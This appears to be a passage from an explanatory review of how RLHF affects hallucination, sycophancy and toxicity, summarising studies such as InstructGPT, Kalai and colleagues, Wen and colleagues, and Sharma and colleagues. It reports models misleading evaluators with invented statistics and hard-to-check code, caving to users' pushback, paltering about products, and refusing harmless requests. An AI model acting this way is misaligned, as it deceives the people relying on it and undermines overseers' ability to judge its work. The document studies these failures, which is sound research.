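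| SFT | 21% | 8% |
| InstructGPT | 41% | 17% |

The SFT model was no better than GPT-3 on misconceptions, but when given a text to work from, it hallucinated far less than either of the other two models.

The paper puts InstructGPT's hallucination rate at 21 per cent rather than 17. Its chart has separate bars for GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples, SFT, PPO and PPO-ptx. Each bar combines all three model sizes because there were too few ratings to separate them. The caption in OpenAI's announcement also says its results are combined across sizes, but its toxicity figures are identical to the paper's figures for the 175-billion-parameter models alone. The announcement's hallucination figures might also cover only the largest models, or the 17 per cent might belong to a different version of PPO. Neither publication explains the discrepancy. With either figure, InstructGPT hallucinated about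 half as often as GPT-3 and at least twice as often as the SFT model.

Some of GPT-3's 41 per cent hallucination rate probably has little to do with truthfulness. GPT-3 often failed to recognise requests, so when asked to summarise an article, it might have continued the article instead. Any new information it added would count as a hallucination. A model can avoid this error just by learning what a summary is, which demonstrations teach well.

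### Why did the SFT model invent less?

The simplest explanation is that its answers were shorter. Suppose each sentence has a 4 per cent chance of containing an invented detail, independently of the others. The chance that an answer contains at least one is:

Two sentences: 1 − 0.96² ≈ 8 per cent

Five sentences: 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18 per cent

A difference in length could therefore produce almost all of the gap between SFT and InstructGPT, even if both models were equally likely to make a false statement in each sentence.

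Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. The SFT model imitated short demonstrations. On the automatic version of TruthfulQA, about 24 per cent of its answers were true but uninformative, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-3 and 2 per cent for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also suspected that the SFT model was writing "very short or degenerate responses" in the toxicity tests. But they don't report how long each model's closed-domain answers were, so the explanation remains an inference.

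Another possibility is that the reward model rewarded extra detail. OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data. If they ranked a full summary with one unsupported detail above a shorter, accurate one, the policy would have learned to write fuller summaries and occasionally invent details. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT model 73 per cent of the time. But that figure covers every kind of customer prompt, and only about a fifth of the reward model's prompts were closed-domain, so labellers may have preferred InstructGPT for reasons other than extra detail.

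Reinforcement learning may not have increased hallucination. InstructGPT started from a different model than the SFT model in these comparisons, one trained on the demonstrations for far fewer passes. Nobody has published a hallucination rate for that starting model. If the rate was 17 per cent, reinforcement learning made no difference, and if it was 25 per cent, reinforcement learning reduced hallucination. Measuring the starting model and counting invented details per sentence would settle most of the question.

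### How demonstrations can teach a model to invent facts

Demonstrations carry a different risk when the facts aren't in the prompt. Suppose a customer asks when a small bridge opened, and a labeller looks it up and writes "14 May 1931". If the base model had already learned the date from its original training text, fine-tuning on this demonstration trains it to state a fact it has learned. If it hadn't, the model can lower the loss either by memorising this one date or by becoming more likely to give an exact date whenever someone asks this kind of question. The second change also lowers the loss on other demonstrations, so the model may learn to produce a date whether or not it has learned the correct one.

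Conversely, a labeller who writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could answer correctly teaches it to withhold information. Labellers can't see which questions the model can answer correctly, so they can't reliably avoid either mistake. John Schulman of the InstructGPT team gave this explanation in a 2023 talk.

In the FLAME project, Lin, Gao and colleagues found that the usual alignment process doesn't improve factual accuracy and often leads a model to make more false statements. They traced part of the problem to training on new or unfamiliar knowledge, and found causes in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite a 2024 study in which Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on new information. The hallucination rate fell at first and rose later. A possible explanation is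 that a model first learns what a good answer looks like and only afterwards absorbs the unfamiliar facts.

This seems to conflict with Kalai and colleagues' other statement that RLHF and similar methods reduce hallucination, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both findings may be right, because they concern different kinds of falsehood. The truth about broken mirrors appears many times in the training text alongside the myth, and most labellers can recognise it, so their comparisons can teach the model which of the two to give. The opening date of a small bridge may appear only once or not at all, and a labeller who doesn't look it up can't tell the right date from a plausible wrong one.

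The mismatch account doesn't explain InstructGPT's own results very well. In closed-domain tasks the prompt supplies the facts, so what the model knew beforehand matters much less. TruthfulQA mostly asks about well-known subjects. Testing the account would require questions about obscure facts and a record of which ones the base model could already answer. Ouyang and colleagues had no such test.

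In principle, reinforcement learning could undo some of the damage, because it trains the model on its own answers instead of a labeller's. If the model guesses a date and the reward model scores the guess below an admission of ignorance, the model becomes less likely to guess. No one has to know in advance what the model knows. But this works only if the labellers who compared the answers recognised bad guesses and ranked them lower.

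### Why base models guess

Base models also invent facts, so demonstrations can't be the only source of the problem. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models would do this even if their training text contained no errors.

Their argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a quiz made up half of valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they appear in the training text, and half of random plausible errors. To turn the language model into a contestant, call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let *m* be the share of the quiz it gets wrong, and |V| the number of valid statements. Then:

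share of the model's own statements that are errors ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it would classify as valid and those statements' share of the training text. Ordinary training on text narrows this gap, so δ should be small for a base model. When both terms are small, the error rate is at least about twice the quiz failure rate.

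Spelling follows patterns, so *m* is low and the bound allows a model to make very few errors. There is no pattern for predicting the birthday of someone who isn't in the training text, so the model can do no better than chance on the quiz.

This predicts that a base model will hallucinate at least as often as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many the text left out, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because those appear many times.

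The result is a lower bound under simplified conditions and applies only to base models. A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" to every question about a birthday, but that makes δ large, because that answer isn't common in the training text.

### What happens to calibration

A small δ is a weak form of calibration. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that a well-aligned model shouldn't hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) says that, in practice, post-training (everything developers do to a base model after its original training) reduces both hallucination and calibration.

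This is less serious than it sounds, because "calibration" has two meanings. In the theorem, it means that the model's probabilities match how often statements appear in text. Users care whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that always answers that it doesn't know a stranger's birthday is being honest with the user, even though it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

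Post-training can also worsen a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after post-training.

Reinforcement learning could do this because the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, and these match how often each is right. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.05 higher, then with InstructGPT's β of 0.02 its odds rise by a factor of exp(2.5), or about 12. The ideal policy would give that answer 95 per cent of the time, although it's still right only 60 per cent of the time. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, but it pushes the probabilities towards reflecting which answer earns more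 reward instead of how likely each is to be true.

This makes it harder for users to tell a near-certain answer from a marginal one by looking at the model's probabilities. It doesn't necessarily make the model's first choice less accurate. In the example, the model picks the better answer more often than before.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination has survived it because developers choose between models using test scores. They say most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than admitting ignorance, and even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

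"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but even its scale may put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

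*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Call this threshold *t*. To make a model answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the penalty should therefore be *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 50 per cent needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75 per cent needs 3, and a threshold of 90 per cent needs 9. (The 2025 version of the research misprints the penalty for 75 per cent as 2.)

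In an invented example, two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The cautious model replies "I don't know" to the other 40, while the other model guesses at all of them and gets 10 right.

| Penalty for an error | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | 60 | −200 |

With no penalty, the guesser wins despite making 30 false statements.

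SimpleQA tests models on 4,326 factual questions, such as the years in which a particular politician was vice-president. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, according to Kalai and colleagues.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that existing tests state the penalty for a wrong answer and a confidence threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. It doesn't propose a new hallucination test because developers could easily ignore one. The paper calls a model behaviourally calibrated if, for any stated threshold, it answers only when its confidence is higher. Researchers can check this from the model's answers alone, without seeing its internal probabilities.

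An experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tested how the change would affect developers' choices, using a simple method of reducing hallucination. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the models did better with the method than without it at every penalty, although at a penalty of zero the method had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

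Kalai and colleagues also found that the four models declined more often as the stated penalty for an error rose, but were still much too confident. Without the extra checking step, all four had negative scores when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were correct.

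How much hallucination comes from test scores is harder to say. The mathematics is right, and the pressure exists wherever developers choose models by accuracy. But the experiment shows only which method would win under each scoring rule, not that developers who changed their scoring would get more truthful models. Developers can also use whatever scoring they like in their own training, regardless of public leaderboards. When the 2025 version was published, three of the four researchers were at OpenAI, which was in a good position to try this.

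The argument probably applies most directly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the checking program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, training rewards guessing. A policy that is right on a quarter of its guesses averages a reward of 0.25 per guess, compared with 0 for declining. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same guesses would average 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so training would favour "I don't know".

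Human comparisons have no explicit penalty for wrong answers, so the reward for a guess depends on how often labellers prefer it to an admission of ignorance. InstructGPT's labellers were told to reward epistemic humility, and the model became evasive about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. A stronger reward for caution can therefore make a model more cautious where caution isn't needed. A fixed penalty at least makes the trade-off between guessing and admitting ignorance explicit, but someone still has to choose its size. As Kalai and colleagues point out, an invented acronym does less harm than a false statement about how many people a lift can carry.

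### Do reasoning models hallucinate less?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with errors that come from a poor method. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found the single D. The task is hard partly because language models receive text as tokens. V3 had to count letters inside chunks such as "EEP", while R1 broke the chunks apart first.

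Reasoning step by step can't supply a fact the model never learned. If someone's birthday isn't in the training text, the best a reasoning model can do is decline to answer. Whether it does seems to depend on its training. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are reasoning models, but o4-mini answers almost everything, while GPT-5-mini often declines. The four overconfident models in the SimpleQA experiment were also reasoning models.

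OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 research, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but still does so. Part of such an improvement may come from declining more questions, so a hallucination rate, like a truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, is hard to interpret without the share of correct answers.

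Letting a model search the web helps with facts it never learned. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a text-based browser, did best on TruthfulQA among the early models that Lin and colleagues compared, but it scored well below humans. When a search finds nothing useful, a model may still make something up if its training gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

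## Do labellers reward answers that sound right but are wrong?

Labellers sometimes reward wrong answers that sound right. They generally prefer true answers when they can recognise them, but they can choose a false one if it sounds confident, agrees with the user or would take too long to check. RLHF then rewards whatever made that answer convincing. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in ordinary training, and the best-known experiment on the question turned out to have a serious flaw.

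### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Correctness is whether an answer is right, as experts with unlimited time would judge it.
- Approval is whether a person with limited time accepts the answer.
- The training reward is an automatic estimate of approval, usually from a reward model.

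RLHF maximises only the training reward. Suppose labellers like answers that quote a source but rarely look up the quotations. A reward model trained on their choices will score answers with quotations higher, whether or not the quotations are real, and the policy will learn to include quotations, even invented ones. The invented quotations will also convince people, because the reward model was trained on the choices of people who rarely checked. In the usual cases of over-optimisation, a person can see that the high-scoring text is bad.

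Approval can therefore rise while correctness stays the same. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that people accept, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they accept (the false positive rate). Then:

approval = *c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

If half of a model's answers are correct, and people accept 80 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 60 per cent. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people accept 65 per cent of them, approval rises to 72.5 per cent. A developer who measured only approval would think the model had improved, even though half its answers are still wrong.

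### An experiment with known answers

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks where they knew the right answers. In QuALITY, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In APPS, the model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

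The researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on examples, then trained them further with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest official tests. This was a reasonable stand-in for human judgement, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and the reward matched their verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other.

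Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew which outputs came from the model trained with PPO.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
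|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They also seem to have rejected more correct answers. Approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6. If correctness was constant and evaluators had only accepted more wrong answers, the two would have risen equally, so evaluators must also have accepted about 5 fewer correct answers per 100 questions.

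The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the PPO model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. Before PPO, the model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent and supported by invented statistics or selective quotations. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions. One program from the PPO model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

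Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. These models were correct more often, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the other rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers convincing.

### What the training setup left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had meant to build on this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they ran the code, the model trained with PPO gave the same letter, A or B, for almost every QuALITY question. Before PPO, the model already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time.

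They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage. So the policy usually had to guess, and the reward model could only reward arguments that sounded good, because it couldn't identify wrong guesses or invented quotations.

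Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage for both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50 per cent. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Something besides the missing text must therefore have contributed to the original result.

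Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They add that they never prompted the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so.

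Chandna and colleagues are right that this wasn't a standard setup, and the original paper didn't mention either limitation. A developer who wanted correct answers about a document would let the model read it. The reply is more convincing about labellers, who do have to judge claims they can't check. The human results therefore still show what can happen when the reward has no connection to the facts, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect is in normal training.

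The repeat experiment shows that correctness can improve, but it involved no human judges, so people might still find the 28 per cent of answers that remained wrong more convincing than the wrong answers from before training. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

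### Confident answers and long answers

People also miss errors in ordinary text, without any training against their judgement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles. Some prompts told the model to sound cautious and unsure, and others told it to sound authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused the request:

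| Style | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the authoritative responses were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they noticed only about one in eleven of the errors in authoritative responses, compared with more than half of those in cautious responses. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 responses per style and knew what they were looking for. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors.

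Assertive responses also got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that a confident tone caused the higher marks, because better answers may also sound more confident. But in a separate set of 900 responses, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. Labellers who rank answers by overall quality may therefore place a confident but wrong answer above a refusal.

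Rewarding confidence would be reasonable if models sounded confident only when they were likely to be right. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive an explanation sounded and the model's internal certainty. However, the researchers had prompted for different levels of assertiveness, which would weaken any natural connection.

It is less clear whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of perceived quality. They call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

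Length has a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer responses until the responses became repetitive. This preference is partly sensible, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. But Hosking and colleagues cite a comparison of answers to programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human's 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Its researchers attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

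### Agreement with the user

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the reader. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When asked which country produced the most rice in 2020, GPT-4 correctly answered China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when challenged like this.

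This shows that the assistants were sycophantic, but not that labellers caused this. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe how the two responses differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They calculated how well each feature predicted the labeller's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful responses.

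In a more direct test, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when the correction explained why the user was wrong, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model, so these results are for very persuasive sycophantic replies, not typical ones.

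People also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up. They were also judging someone else's misconception, so they had less reason to welcome agreement than the user would.

Training on preferences can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses repeated fewer of the user's mistakes and gave in less often to the user's suggested answer. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated more of users' mistakes, and its feedback on their work became more biased towards what they wanted to hear. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the original training text or the demonstrations must have contributed. Claude 2's reward model did not remove it,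 as one that strongly penalised sycophancy should have.

More recent work suggests that the effect depends heavily on whose preferences a developer uses. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated cases in which the user was right from cases in which the user was wrong, since agreeing with a correct statement isn't sycophantic. They used an AI grader, which matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92 per cent of test cases. The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

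| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because it occurs when the user is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people voted on answers to their own prompts and strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, the dataset collected in five countries, slightly preferred answers that disagreed with such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the annotators' role may explain part of the difference.

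In Anthropic's data, labellers preferred the more agreeable response in 59 per cent of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. Reinforcement learning can magnify a weak preference like this, though a good reward model would learn to favour agreement mainly when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the data, so they couldn't measure the effect.

The researchers found two sources of sycophancy that don't involve labellers. AI judges can introduce it when they grade responses against written criteria. For example, an AI-written rubric for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values likely to cause this problem and trained a small model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each one. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent when the rubrics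 emphasised these values and 36.9 per cent when they suppressed them. For values picked at random, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

Personalisation is the other source of sycophancy. When the researchers placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Adding a memory feature could therefore make a model more sycophantic, even if its training doesn't change.

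### When users' satisfaction is the reward

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest example from a real product. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

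If OpenAI's explanation is right, users' ratings encouraged flattery while the existing reward had been limiting it, so the incident is evidence both for and against preference training. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has made production systems misleading, but doubt that Wen's experiment shows how often training on paid annotators' judgements does the same. Annotators work from instructions and usually have no personal stake in the answer, whereas users may click thumbs-up just because an answer pleases them.

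*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained for immediate user satisfaction. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for the truth. The main test is a simulated shop where customers can see only the prices and must ask an assistant about everything else. In one example, a customer wants a television with an OLED screen, but the assistant has no information about the screen type of two of the three televisions. Before RLHF, the assistant said it lacked this information, but afterwards it said those two "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

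When the assistant had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, the share of Llama 3 8B responses claiming that it did rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent.

The researchers also tried to measure whether the model had become confused about the facts or had stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to each answer as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is:

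index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

The index is near 1 when a model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. It is low for an honest model that is sometimes mistaken, because its claims follow its beliefs, and for one that consistently lies, because its claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, which suggests that the model still represented the facts but had become less likely to report them. However, probabilities on a multiple-choice question are only a rough measure of belief.

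Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language, first in the shop and then in BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 different assistant roles:

| Category | Meaning | Increase in the shop | Increase in BullshitEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% |
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% |
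| Weasel words | Vague phrases that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | 9.9% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% |

The customer loss associated with paltering also nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would miss paltering, because each statement in it is true.

The counts depend on an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, its verdicts matched the majority's 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and always did when at least 80 per cent of people agreed. But people hardly agreed with each other: their agreement scores were between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance. The judge is a fair substitute for a majority vote, but the vote is often weak evidence of whether a phrase is empty rhetoric. The figures for false claims about products are more convincing,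 because it is much easier to tell whether an assistant said a television had a particular screen.

### What helps labellers notice errors

Telling labellers to check facts doesn't seem to help much. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google, but they missed most factual errors. The workers received £0.60 to check two responses for seven kinds of error, and median pay was over £13 an hour. This implies they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, which is hardly enough time to look up several claims.

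Asking labellers to rate accuracy separately helps only partly, because their overall impression of a response affects that rating. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written for a different prompt. These responses were no less accurate than usual, but crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them, apparently because they answered the given prompt badly. People who looked for specific errors first gave overall scores that depended more on those errors, so a developer who wants accuracy to count should probably have labellers check for errors before they rank the responses.

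Selecting labellers carefully isn't enough to stop them rewarding answers that sound right but are wrong. Wen and colleagues trained 45 freelancers and 20 programming students, then kept only the 35 freelancers and 10 students who did well enough. Error rates in the experiment still rose among those selected.

None of these experiments varied the time limit alone, so it is harder to say how much a longer limit would help. Wen's task-specific reward model learned from judgements people made without a time limit, but it still rewarded misleading arguments, probably because it never received the passage. Careful labelling is partly wasted if the reward model can't use the information the labellers relied on. The rise from 49 to 72 per cent reported by Chandna and colleagues is the most encouraging result here, although they changed several things at once.

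AI assistance improved labelling on factual questions in the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, but it may be less useful against errors that training has made hard to spot. A model that catches careless mistakes could miss the ones that remain after RLHF. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of help, including critiques written by a model and debates between two models, but note that most of this research hadn't tested whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors.

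Developers can also adjust the reward model. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. This took almost no extra effort and led the reward model to choose less sycophantic responses, though it was still far from perfect. They also compared the reward model, with and without the request, against an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. A model wrote 4,096 deliberately sycophantic replies to each misconception, and they had each judge pick the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the ordinary reward model's choices were sycophantic, compared with 25 per cent of the ideal judge's. With the request for truthful answers, the reward model's share was between the two.

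Another option is to bypass human judgement and look inside the model for signs of deception. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it. The method did little better than chance on their own PPO model.

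## Does human feedback make models less toxic, and does that make them less helpful?

Human feedback makes a model less toxic only when it rewards harmless answers. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first, and with no special instruction the model was about as toxic as GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be offensive. Other developers trained directly against harmful answers. This worked, but many models also refused harmless requests. Newer methods reduce these refusals by rewarding a model for whatever help it can safely give.

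### How researchers score toxicity

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) created *RealToxicityPrompts*, the test that OpenAI used. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. A model receives the first half and continues it.

People would take far too long to read so many continuations, so a program called Perspective API scores them. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained it on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

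Gehman and colleagues had GPT-3 continue each prompt 25 times. At least one continuation was toxic for 87 per cent of the toxic prompts and 50 per cent of the non-toxic ones. These figures reflect the worst of 25 continuations, so they can be high even if toxic continuations are rare. If each continuation had an independent 2.7 per cent chance of being toxic, about half the prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation.

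The scorer systematically overestimates the toxicity of texts that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of texts in African American English. It is also less reliable on text written by language models, which is what this test produces. When Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements, the correlation was 0.83 for text from the web but 0.65 for text written by GPT-2.

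Jigsaw also retrains the scorer from time to time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that testing the same models on different dates led to different conclusions. InstructGPT's scores can therefore be compared with GPT-3's in the same study, but not with those of a model tested years later. The service shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the test as it was.

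### InstructGPT became more obedient

Ouyang and colleagues drew 5,000 prompts from the dataset, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic, and tested each model with three instructions. One version had no instruction, one told the model to be respectful, and one told it to be as biased as possible. The table gives the average toxicity scores of the models with 175 billion parameters:

| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be biased |
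|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| PPO | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, but it responded more strongly to instructions. Its toxicity scores varied by 0.20 across instructions, compared with 0.05 for GPT-3, because it followed both those that called for more toxic output and those that called for less. When asked for biased output, it scored 40 per cent higher than GPT-3.

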